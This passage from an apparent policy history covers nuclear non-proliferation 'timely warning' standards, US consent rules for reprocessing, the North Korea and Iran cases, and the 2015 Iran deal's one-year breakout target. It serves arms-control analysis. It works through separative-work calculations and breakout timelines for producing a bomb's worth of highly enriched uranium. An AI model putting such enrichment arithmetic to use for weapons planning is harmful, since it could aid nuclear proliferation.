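Cheap uranium does little to reassure a country that has none and fears that its supplier will cut it off. The State Department argued that America had to be a reliable supplier to have any influence over its customers. Wohlstetter thought this meant America could keep its influence only by never using it. India had guessed correctly that Washington would not punish it, whereas South Korea had cancelled a reprocessing plant under pressure. But he accepted part of the State Department's argument. In 1974 the United States had stopped taking new foreign orders for enrichment, and other countries had hurried to build their own plants. An unreliable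 supplier can therefore shorten the world's conversion times, which is why his own plan included a secure supply of low-enriched fuel.

The objection about allies is harder to answer. The United States had authorised its companies to offer Japan a reprocessing plant and had not objected when France sold it one, yet it opposed a French sale to South Korea. One can defend the difference on the grounds that nobody expected to have to stop a Japanese bomb. Wohlstetter replied that exceptions wreck the rule. The South Koreans cited Japan as a precedent, and the French noted that the American representative at the IAEA had approved the agreement for a plant in Pakistan that Washington was now denouncing. Wohlstetter preferred to reassure allies with security guarantees and conventional weapons, which would give them less reason to want a bomb.

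An ally can also change sides within the working life of a reactor. Wohlstetter mentioned in passing that the Shah of Iran, then a close American ally, planned to have 10,000 trained nuclear specialists. The Shah fell from power in 1979.

### The "foremost consideration"

Foreign customers generally needed American consent before reprocessing fuel of American origin or sending it abroad for reprocessing. Greenberg's legal history of the dispute, *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2019), reports that officials gave this consent almost routinely before 1978. Congress wanted a test for granting it. *B-219816, Jan 28, 1988* (1988), a legal opinion from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traces the bargaining over the test's wording.

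The first House bill came close to the warning-time criterion. It would have barred consent unless officials certified that reprocessing would take place under conditions that gave the United States timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could turn the material into a bomb. The House committee said the warning should be at least roughly as long as for used low-enriched fuel in verified storage in a country with no reprocessing plant, but declined to name a number of days or months. Ordinary reprocessing failed this test because nobody could count on more than a few days or weeks of warning. The committee also told officials to assume, as the IAEA does, that the country had already done its weapons research and lacked only the material.

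President Carter's officials objected that a strict reading would rule out every kind of reprocessing and spoil negotiations with other countries, and Congress gave way. The U.S. Congress's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (1978) required the Secretaries of Energy and State to judge that an approval would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation, giving "foremost consideration" to timely warning. The rule covered reprocessing in new plants and the return of more than 500 grams of separated plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons. Congress also specified that the section was not meant to prohibit reprocessing permanently or unconditionally.

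The Act is weaker than the criterion, which rules out any plant that gives too little warning. Under the Act, too little warning only counts heavily against the plant. The Senate committee said that officials could approve a request without timely warning if a strong combination of other factors, such as an alliance with the United States or a stable government, made up for it.

The Act also addressed concerns about fuel supply by requiring the President to seek an international fuel authority and propose a stockpile of low-enriched uranium, enough to run about a hundred large reactors for a year. The authority would supply countries without nuclear weapons only if they accepted inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants.

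### Can politics count as warning?

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration approved the return of plutonium from France to Switzerland and Japan. Its reports to Congress cited the countries' good records and the IAEA safeguards at the sites. Senator John Glenn, who had steered the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act through the Senate, complained that none of this showed how fast either country could build a bomb.

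Leonard Weiss, a member of Glenn's staff, read the standard as, in effect, the warning-time criterion. He called the time that an effective diplomatic response would need "reaction time". All sides agreed that conversion time was a technical matter and that reaction time was partly political, but they disagreed about detection.

The administration argued that, in some countries, the United States would learn of a diversion before it happened. Suppose plutonium can be made into a bomb in ten days, and American intelligence notices the recruitment of weapons designers six months before anyone touches the plutonium. The warning time is then more than six months. This calculation is correct because recruitment is the first step of conversion, so warning time should be counted from then. But the extra months exist only if somebody notices the recruitment and interprets it correctly, and friendly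 relations with a government don't guarantee either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses nuclear exports, wanted to exclude politics from the estimate of warning time and consider it in the overall judgment of risk instead.

GAO accepted the administration's reading in January 1988 but held that political factors could count only where they changed the time between the first sign of a diversion and a finished bomb. They could not replace a technical estimate of conversion time. The reports on Switzerland and Japan contained no such estimate, so they fell short of what Congress had intended.

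The same opinion dealt with agreements that gave Sweden, Norway and Finland consent for 30 years to send used fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing. Three members of Congress and several public interest groups had challenged this kind of advance approval in court, but a judge dismissed the case in 1985 as a political question. GAO found the agreements permissible. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and the separated plutonium could not go back to the three countries without a new American decision, so American officials would still have to consider the warning time before any of it was returned.

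The agreement with Japan, signed in November 1987, removed that later decision. It gave Japan consent for 30 years to reprocess fuel at home and to bring back plutonium from Britain and France, and it also covered Japanese plants not yet built. The administration conceded that Japan had enough material for a bomb and had, or could get, most of the technology. But it argued that Japan would still have to reassign key people to a weapons programme and acquire special equipment it could not obtain at home, and that Washington would notice.

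On 29 February 1988, GAO (1988) concluded that this agreement failed both the timely warning standard and the Act's requirements for American consent. It objected that nobody could be confident about Japan's technical abilities, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries for the next 30 years, but it did not find that Japan could build a bomb too quickly in 1988. The agreement let Washington suspend its consent only in the most extreme circumstances. GAO suggested writing the conditions into the agreement and approving each request separately under a faster procedure.

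The Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also opposed the agreement, and majorities of the responsible committees in both houses had challenged it. But in March the Senate rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement took effect that summer. In 1996 the United States gave the countries of Euratom even broader consent. Greenberg describes successive administrations systematically dismantling the Act's restrictions in the two decades after 1978. The standard is still law, but in practice the allies' objection prevailed, because Washington gave long-term consent to the customers with the largest reprocessing programmes.

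### Response times in North Korea and Iran

Neither Wohlstetter nor GAO said how long a response takes. Two cases from the following years give some idea.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors' findings didn't match North Korea's first declaration to the agency and suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until December 2002, when North Korea restarted its reactor programme and expelled the inspectors. The next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 9 October 2006 it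 tested a bomb. Five days later the Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme.

In Iran's case, the warning came from an exiled opposition group, which in August 2002 disclosed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water site at Arak. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, but the agreement broke down in 2005. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance that September, and the first UN sanctions followed on 23 December 2006.

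| Country | Clock starts | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Non-compliance finding, April 1993 | Negotiated freeze, October 1994 | Almost 19 months |
| North Korea | Non-compliance finding, April 1993 | First UN nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 13½ years |
| North Korea | Announcement that it was leaving the treaty, January 2003 | First UN nuclear sanctions, October 2006 | 3 years 9 months |
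| Iran | Public disclosure, August 2002 | Negotiated suspension, October 2003 | 14 months |
| Iran | Public disclosure, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Iran | Non-compliance finding, September 2005 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 15 months |

All of these intervals are longer than a year, but governments may have taken more time than they needed. Iran's plant was unfinished in 2002, so nobody faced a deadline of a few months. When governments did face one, they could move faster. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel that held enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States started to seek sanctions, former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang, and by late June North Korea had agreed to a freeze while the two sides talked. This took about six weeks, but it followed a year of diplomacy and involved offering North Korea something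 it wanted.

Long cases also attract more study than short ones. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* examines North Korea alongside Iraq, German rearmament after the First World War and an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The German case runs from 1919 to 1935 and the Soviet one from 1983 to 1993. The institute chose cases that lasted years so that it could follow how each side's behaviour changed, which means these cases can't show how long a typical response takes.

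The events of 2003 are stronger evidence against the one-year figure than any average. North Korea acted openly, so the detection delay was close to zero. It said it had reprocessed all 8,000 of its stored fuel rods by the middle of the year, about six months after it expelled the inspectors. A year's warning would have been twice that long, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions for more than three years. China opposed them, the United States was going to war in Iraq, and an attack on the reactor site would have been very dangerous because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Countries did very little with the warning they had, much as Baruch's aide John Hancock had feared in 1946.

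A year can be enough for a response that governments have agreed on beforehand, an air strike by one country, or a bargain with a willing government. It was not enough for the usual sequence, in which the IAEA investigates, its Board votes and the Security Council negotiates sanctions. In Iran's case, it took four years and four months for the Council to act, and even then Iran went on enriching uranium.

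## Breakout time: the one-year rule in the 2015 Iran agreement

Iran was still enriching uranium in 2013, when talks with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) began to make progress. It had about 19,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. According to Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until mid-2013, these could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in about two months (*Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, 2014).

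An interim deal in November 2013 froze most of Iran's nuclear programme while diplomats worked on a lasting one. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted Iran to give up every centrifuge. American officials agreed that this would be the best outcome but thought no Iranian government could accept it. Even without centrifuges, Iran would have kept the knowledge to build new ones. The officials therefore asked how much enrichment Iran could keep without being able to make a bomb quickly. They measured this by breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, not counting the time to build the bomb itself.

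### How one year became the target

The Wisconsin Project, an American group that studies the spread of weapons, traced the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore described a year's notice as a compromise the administration would settle for. He thought it would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

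Two months later Einhorn wrote that people outside government were talking about a breakout time of six to twelve months. He thought Iran could meet that with 2,000 to 6,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, and a much smaller stock of enriched uranium. At a Senate hearing in April, a senator asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether he was aiming for a year. According to a transcript in The Iran Primer's *Kerry*, he answered that six to twelve months would be "significantly more" than the current two months, though he wasn't saying he would settle for that. The Jerusalem Post's *Kerry* reported an objection from Robert Menendez, the committee's chairman, that the United States would be unravelling the whole sanctions regime for a lead time not far from what it already had.

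By October Kerry was promising a breakout time of at least a year. In January 2015 his deputy, Antony Blinken, told the Senate that the administration was entirely focused on keeping Iran at least a year from a bomb's worth of material. In February, about thirteen months after the one-year minimum was floated in an interview as a compromise, the British Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the six powers' "key red line".

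None of these statements included an estimate of how long a response would take. The usual justification, as the Wisconsin Project reconstructed it, was that a year would be long enough to detect the violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack the plants before Iran had enough material for a weapon. Einhorn explained that an attack would probably come last because other governments would be more likely to accept it as legitimate if diplomacy had already failed. Diplomacy in the IAEA's Board and the Security Council, and over new sanctions, could take many months.

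The sanctions stage is the weak part of this reasoning. The first UN sanctions on Iran came 15 months after the IAEA Board's finding and did not stop the enrichment. Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist quoted by the Wisconsin Project, thought it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to reverse a decision to build a bomb within a year. He concluded that military action would be the best bad option. If so, a year is more than the response needs, because an air strike takes far less time to prepare. The extra months would mainly let governments show that they had tried something else first.

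Einhorn saw "no definite answer" to how long the breakout time should be. He wanted to deter Iran's leaders from attempting a breakout, and thought a shorter time would do if they were sure that inspectors would catch them early and that the punishment would be severe. He therefore wanted the Security Council to promise in advance to meet urgently after a violation, and Congress to authorise the president beforehand to use force. The eventual deal took up part of this idea by letting earlier sanctions "snap back" if Iran broke its commitments, which would shorten the response time.

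Detection also uses up part of the year. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that if Iran did not hide what it was doing, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the agency's Board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors might depend on dust samples from the plant. The first results would take at least two months, and a second set of samples, with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. In that case, a breakout time of twelve months would leave about nine for the response.

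Some critics thought the target had more to do with domestic politics than with response times. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) expected the figure to be the main selling point when Kerry presented a deal to a sceptical Congress. From the other side of the debate, Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) criticised the demand as a gamble that could prevent a deal, because it required Iran to give up most of its centrifuges.

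### The year is not in the agreement

On 2 April 2015 Iran and the six powers announced the outline of a deal in Lausanne. Their joint statement had little detail, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* noted, and most of the numbers came from a separate American summary, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Under the terms in that summary, the breakout time would increase from two or three months to "at least one year, for a duration of at least ten years". The Carnegie Endowment (2015) advised caution about such summaries, because Iran had disputed the American account of the interim deal in 2013.

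The final agreement, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), followed in Vienna on 14 July. Neither its nuclear provisions nor its detailed technical annex, *Annex I* (published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service), specifies a breakout time. Iran promised to limit its number of centrifuges and its stockpile of enriched uranium. The one-year figure appears only in governments' descriptions of those limits, such as *JCPOA What You Need to Know*, in which the White House promised a breakout time of at least a year "during the first decade".

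Negotiators wrote the deal this way because inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh cylinders of uranium, but they can't observe a breakout time, which has to be calculated from assumptions. The drawback is that if the American assumptions had been wrong, Iran could have kept every promise and still been only eight months, rather than a year, from having enough material for a bomb.

### The enrichment calculation

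An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and splits it into two streams: a product that contains more uranium-235 and a remainder, called the tails, that contains less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU:

**SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)**

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms of uranium, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V is called the value function:

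**V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))**

It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much purer the two outputs are, taken together, than the feed was.

A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment that is 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 kg of uranium. Suppose that Iran starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. All the uranium-235 in the feed has to end up in one of the two outputs, which fixes the amount of feed:

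**F = P × (p − t) / (f − t) = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,062 kg**

The tails are the rest, about 6,035 kg. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. Multiplying each by its mass gives

**SWU ≈ 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = 5,360.**

So one bomb's worth takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium. (Heinonen used a round figure of 5,000. The result falls if the plant leaves more uranium-235 in the tails, at the price of using more feed.)

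The agreement let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas, enriched to 3.67 per cent, so Iran could have started from this stock instead of natural uranium. About a third of the compound's weight is fluorine, so 300 kg contains 203 kg of uranium. By the same formula, enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes 4.66 SWU per kilogram, or about 940 SWU for the whole stock. That leaves 5,360 − 940 = 4,420, or about 4,400 SWU, still to be done.

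The agreement allowed 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges. At 0.9 SWU each per year, they would deliver 4,554 SWU a year. The breakout time is then

**4,420 / 4,554 = 0.97 years, or just under twelve months.**

This ideal figure assumes that Iran could arrange its machines perfectly for making bomb material and start at once. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the existing cascades (groups of centrifuges linked by pipes) were set up for reactor fuel, not for 90 per cent enrichment. Albright (2014), in *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, reported simulations by his American research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, that allowed for such practical matters, including two weeks to prepare. For 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of hexafluoride at 3.5 per cent, the simulations gave one year, compared with about nine months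 from the ideal formula at 0.9 SWU per machine. A real breakout under the agreement's limits might therefore have taken longer than a year, if the machines performed no better than the Americans assumed.

### Why the early steps take most of the work

Now suppose that the stock is enriched to 60 per cent instead. With so rich a starting material, Iran could afford to leave 20 per cent in the tails. It would need 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 48.6 kg of uranium, and the tails would weigh 20.8 kg. With V(0.2) = 0.832 and V(0.6) = 0.081, the work is

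**SWU ≈ 48.8 + 17.3 − 3.9 = 62.**

The 5,060 IR-1s could do that in five days, not counting the time to set them up.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is much more than two-thirds of the way to 90 per cent, because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238 and nearly all of it goes at the start. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to 26 at 3.67 per cent enrichment, four at 20 per cent and two-thirds at 60 per cent. An operator who has made reactor fuel has already removed about 114 of the original 140 atoms. Each later step also has far less material to process.

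The table gives the separative work still needed to produce one significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The tails assay is 0.3 per cent in every row to make the rows comparable, which is why the figure in the last row is above 62 SWU.

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Work left | Share of work already done | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | None | 14 months |
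| 3.67% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 64% | 5 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 90% | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 98% | 10 days |

A country can do most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb while making ordinary reactor fuel, in full view of inspectors and without breaking any rule, so a limit on centrifuges is not enough by itself to keep breakout time at one year.

### How each limit changes the breakout time

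The next table changes one limit at a time, using the same formula and 0.9 SWU per IR-1.

| Change | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| None (the agreement's limits) | 11.6 months |
| 10,000 IR-1s instead of 5,060 | 6 months |
| 5,060 IR-2m machines instead of IR-1s | 3 months |
| A stock of 1,000 kg instead of 300 kg | 6 months |
| 300 kg enriched to 20% instead of 3.67% | 6 weeks |
| No enriched stock at all | 14 months |

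Twice as many centrifuges do the same enrichment work in half the time. The agreement required Iran to cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, its main plant, to 5,060, all of them IR-1s. Iran could keep another 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, but could not use them on uranium.

The negotiators limited the number of centrifuges because a limit on their output, measured in SWU, would have been too easy to undo. Albright recounts that Iran offered to keep its centrifuges but run them more slowly and feed them less uranium, which might have cut their output by a third. Operators could have restored the old speed and feed within a day, and the Western side refused.

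Limiting the number of centrifuges does little to limit enrichment if they can be of any type. The IR-2m, which Iran had already installed in large numbers, produced about 3.7 SWU a year in a full cascade, four times as much as the IR-1. A newer Iranian model, the IR-8, had a theoretical output of 16 SWU a year. For ten years, the agreement therefore let Iran produce enriched uranium only with IR-1s. Iran could keep testing small numbers of some advanced models, but it had to mix the enriched and depleted streams from the tests back together so that no enriched uranium accumulated.

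The stock limit cut Iran's low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg of hexafluoride. A country with a little over a tonne of hexafluoride at 3.67 per cent can make enough material for a bomb from that alone. With less, it must also feed in natural uranium and use many of its centrifuges for the slow first step of enrichment. Some proposals would not have counted uranium that Iran had converted from gas into oxide, the powder used in fuel. Albright insisted that the cap cover oxide too, because he estimated that converting it back would add only a few weeks to the breakout time. The final cap covers all chemical forms, with exceptions for finished fuel under certain conditions.

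The cap on the stock of reactor-grade uranium was the easiest limit to exceed, because the permitted centrifuges went on making more. At full output, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges produce about 120 kg of hexafluoride a month, and Iran had to sell the surplus abroad or dilute it. If Iran had blamed transport problems and held back the shipments for six months, the stock would have reached about 1,000 kg and the breakout time would have halved. Albright therefore thought a stock limit was a useful addition to a low number of centrifuges but a poor substitute for it.

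The limit on the stock depended on the limit on enrichment, 3.67 per cent. If Iran had been free to enrich to 20 per cent, its 300 kg would have been more than enough for a bomb, with nine-tenths of the enrichment work already done. Iran also had to dispose of its existing uranium enriched to up to 20 per cent by making it into fuel plates for a research reactor, sending it abroad or diluting it. Even small amounts of this material mattered. In Albright's simulations, 50 kg of hexafluoride enriched to nearly 20 per cent shortened the breakout time about as much as 500 kg enriched to 3.5 per cent.

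The redesign of the unfinished reactor at Arak was meant to reduce how much plutonium it could produce. According to Albright, the original design could have produced up to about nine kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, slightly more than a significant quantity (8 kg). The new core would run at half the power on low-enriched fuel. By the design figures in the annex, it would contain about 1.1 kg of plutonium at the end of a 250-day cycle, of which about 850 grams (78 per cent) would be plutonium-239. At that rate, Iran would have needed about five years of continuous running to collect 8 kg.

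The plutonium's lower purity offered only limited protection, since Wohlstetter had already shown that impure plutonium can still make a destructive bomb. The small quantity mattered more, as did Iran's promises to send the used fuel abroad for the reactor's whole life and to do no reprocessing for 15 years. Iran also agreed to remove the original reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete. Albright had warned that if the vessel and the cooling equipment stayed in place, Iran could return to the old design under some pretext. The twelve-month figure applied to uranium, so these measures did not lengthen it, but they kept plutonium from becoming a faster route.

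According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, inspectors verified that Iran had made the cuts, removing more than 13,000 centrifuges and 98 per cent of its uranium stock.

### How good was an IR-1?

The American estimate assumed that an IR-1 delivered 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. Heinonen and Simon Henderson challenged this in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, written between the Lausanne outline and the final agreement. In August 2014 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, had said that the IR-1 yielded a little under 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson presumed that he was measuring by weight of hexafluoride, which would equal about 1.3 SWU by weight of uranium, and so estimated the breakout time at seven or eight months. The formula above also gives eight months for 5,060 machines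 at 1.3 SWU each.

Iran's figure in the talks was 0.66 SWU, which would give sixteen months. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of two depending on one number that outsiders had to infer from production records. Those records support the Americans better than Salehi does. Heinonen and Henderson found that the machines only occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more, although they thought broken or disconnected centrifuges might be lowering the average. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that Iran had spent eight years trying to build a large stock of enriched uranium, to present the world with an accomplished fact, and had no reason to run its machines below capacity.

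Heinonen and Henderson also worried about the pilot plant at Natanz, where test cascades had a potential output of 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year. They calculated that the breakout time would fall to eight months if these cascades stayed. The final agreement met this objection by requiring Iran to remove the large cascades of IR-2m and IR-4 machines, and to disable one of the IR-1 cascades by taking out the rotors and injecting resin into the pipes.

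As a remedy, they proposed capping total capacity at 5,000 SWU a year. Albright opposed SWU limits because output is hard to measure and easy to change. The agreement was something of a compromise. Iran and the IAEA were to agree on how to measure the machines' performance, and according to the Belfer guide, any significant improvement in the IR-1 would have put Iran over its limit.

### The machines in storage

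The negotiators let Iran keep its surplus centrifuges as spares, stored in a hall at Natanz under constant IAEA monitoring. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas thought it "laughable" to calculate a breakout time as if Iran would leave roughly 14,000 of them in storage while trying to build a bomb quickly.

The Brookings article, whose author had worked on the 2013 American fact sheet, accepted that Iran would use the spares but argued that installing them takes a long time. Workers have to balance each centrifuge and bring it up to speed, and careless work destroys machines. Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 the following year. Inspectors would almost certainly notice an attempt to install 13,000.

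Both sides had a point, because slow installation rules out the worst cases but doesn't preserve the full year, and quick detection can't restore the missing months. If Iran starts reinstalling IR-1s on the first day at 500 a month, its average for the year to November 2013, and uses each as soon as it is in place, its total output grows steadily and reaches 4,420 SWU after a little over eight months. It might be quicker, since its pace had varied and it had at times installed thousands of machines within months. If it starts with its 1,000 stored IR-2m machines and installs nothing else, it takes about seven months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) also gives seven months for the IR-2m case, and calls their redeployment a likely development in a breakout.

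The agreement made the work slower. Iran had to dismantle and store the pipes, valves and electrical equipment along with the centrifuges. But Albright's group had tried to design ways of disabling a centrifuge plant and found that Iran could reverse all of them in less than six months of diligent work. Albright added that American officials had overestimated how long similar measures would last in North Korea. He wanted Iran to destroy some key parts, such as valves and pressure gauges, many of which it had obtained illegally from abroad and would have trouble replacing.

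Destroying all the spares would also have had a drawback. Centrifuges wear out, and Iran would have demanded a factory to make replacements. The Brookings article argued that a legitimate factory would make it much harder to spot machines being built for a hidden plant. With thousands of spares in storage, Iran had no reason to make new IR-1s, and the agreement forbade it to do so until the stock fell to 500. The negotiators accepted a shorter breakout time at Natanz in exchange for a better chance of detecting a hidden plant, which the article described as the greater danger.

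Kuperman's remaining objection was that a bomb might need less than 25 kg of uranium-235. If Iran needed only half as much, the breakout time would fall by more than half, to four and a half months, because the total work would drop to 2,680 SWU while the stock would still contribute 940. The Brookings author answered that a government risking everything on its first bomb would want to be certain it worked, and so wouldn't economise on the uranium.

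All these calculations assume that everything would go well for Iran's engineers. The Belfer guide notes that Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium and couldn't be sure how long it would take. This uncertainty helped to deter a breakout, because Iran's leaders would have had to decide without knowing whether it would take seven months or fifteen. Governments planning a response had to allow for a faster breakout, so seven or eight months was a safer figure for them than twelve.

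### When the limits would have ended

The limits had different durations, counted from 16 January 2016, when the agreement took effect.

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s as the only machines producing enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment no higher than 3.67%; stock no larger than 300 kg | 15 years |
| No enrichment at Fordow; no reprocessing | 15 years |
| Monitoring of the main centrifuge parts (rotors and bellows) | 20 years |
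| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Export of used fuel from Arak | Life of the reactor |

The one-year breakout time would have ended with the first row. What came next depended on a plan that Iran had negotiated with the six powers and given to the IAEA, and which they kept secret until the Associated Press obtained it in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security also saw a copy. During years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines, and add one full cascade each of the more advanced IR-6 and IR-8. The institute estimated the output at the end of year 13 as

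**12,500 + 975 + 1,092 = 14,567 SWU a year,**

about three times the earlier figure. Dividing twelve months by three gave a breakout time of four months. A year earlier, with less information, the institute had estimated six. It conceded that simple scaling might make the time too short, and that the IR-4 had worked badly and the IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes the limits for years 11 to 13 as keeping Iran's overall capacity the same, but the text of the plan contradicts this, since it provides for a steady expansion.

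The limits on enrichment level and stock would have slowed the decline until year 15. Contributors to the Belfer guide disagreed about where it would end. Some expected two or three months, as before the deal, and others a few weeks if the advanced machines worked well. After that, Iran would have faced no limits on the number or type of its centrifuges, where it put them, or how far it enriched. (The United States left the agreement in 2018, so the later stages never took place as planned.)

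After year 13, Iran intended to expand quickly to about 100,000 SWU a year. On paper, that capacity made sense for a civil programme. Heinonen and Henderson calculated that the annual fuel for one large power reactor takes about 120,000 SWU, roughly 24 times as much as a bomb. A plant that can fuel one such reactor can therefore make enough uranium for a bomb from natural feed in about two weeks. Einhorn had argued that Iran's real needs were small for the next 15 to 20 years, because Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor and the world market could supply the rest. The one-year rule was compatible with Iran's civil programme only as long as Iran bought its reactor fuel from abroad.

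## What a breakout figure leaves out, and what happened in Iran after 2018

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and over the next seven years Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to less than a week. Iran did not build a bomb in that time, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and inspectors have not returned to them since. Even before the agreement, critics had argued that breakout time was a poor guide to how close Iran was to a weapon. Events have supported some of their arguments and weakened others.

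### Material is not a weapon

The breakout clock stops at one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, which comes out of the centrifuges as a gas. Engineers still have to turn it into metal, machine the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. If they want to put the bomb on a missile, they also have to make it small and light enough. Specialists call this work weaponisation. When the 2015 talks ended, American intelligence thought it would take Iran a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The estimate assumed that Iran could do the work while its centrifuges were running, which means that, roughly,

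**time to a bomb = breakout time or weaponisation time, whichever is longer.**

(Making the core adds a few weeks, because nobody can start on it without the material.)

In 2015 breakout and weaponisation would each have taken about a year, so leaving out weaponisation did little harm. By the spring of 2022 American officials put breakout time at as little as one week and weaponisation still at about a year. By their figures, breakout time had shrunk about fiftyfold but the time to a bomb had hardly changed. Anyone who thought a one-week breakout time meant Iran could have a bomb in a week was badly misled. Kelsey Davenport had warned about this confusion in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). She cited a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which estimated that Iran was six months from having enough material for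 a bomb and about two years from having the bomb itself.

Defenders of the narrower figure usually argue that enrichment is the part outsiders can watch. It needs a large plant and tonnes of uranium that inspectors can weigh, whereas a few teams could do the weaponisation in ordinary laboratories. Hymans and Gratias (2013) set out this argument in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* but don't accept it. They quote Robert Gates, a former American defence secretary, who didn't know how anyone could verify that a country with enough material had not assembled a weapon. If nobody notices the work until it is finished, weaponisation may add a year to the conversion time without adding any warning time.

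Hymans and Gratias would rather judge a country's status by whether it has tested a bomb. Of the ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons, they count only Israel as having almost certainly done so without a test. American intelligence estimated in the 1990s that North Korea had one or two bombs, based on its plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled. Many experts date Pakistan's bomb to 1990, yet the country's former president Pervez Musharraf said it had no operational weapons until about a year after its 1998 tests. These cases show that a country can have the material for years without having a working bomb. But a test is no use as a warning, because even if spies saw the preparations, as Hymans and Gratias expect, the government could already have moved its finished cores anywhere.

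The estimate of a year for weaponisation is also uncertain. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, told Congress in March 2023, without explaining his assumptions, that Iran would need several months. A crude device too big for a missile would be quicker to build. In January 2025 Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, disputed an estimate that Iran could build even a crude device quickly, because they thought it relied on a mistaken comparison with China's early programme.

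### One bomb is not much use

A government that makes enough material for only one bomb must either test it and have none left, or keep it untested and hope it works. FPRI, the American think tank that had criticised Kerry's "nuclear clock", therefore distinguished nominal breakout time from effective breakout time, the time a country needs to make enough material to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. It thought that two bombs' worth would be enough only if the first test succeeded, and that even three would be a gamble for Iran. Davenport made a similar point and added that making several bombs takes longer and gives others more chances to notice.

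This objection was strong under the 2015 limits. The first bomb would have used up Iran's small stock of enriched uranium, so the second would have had to start from natural uranium. By the formula used for the agreement, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges would have needed about 26 months for two bombs and 40 months for three.

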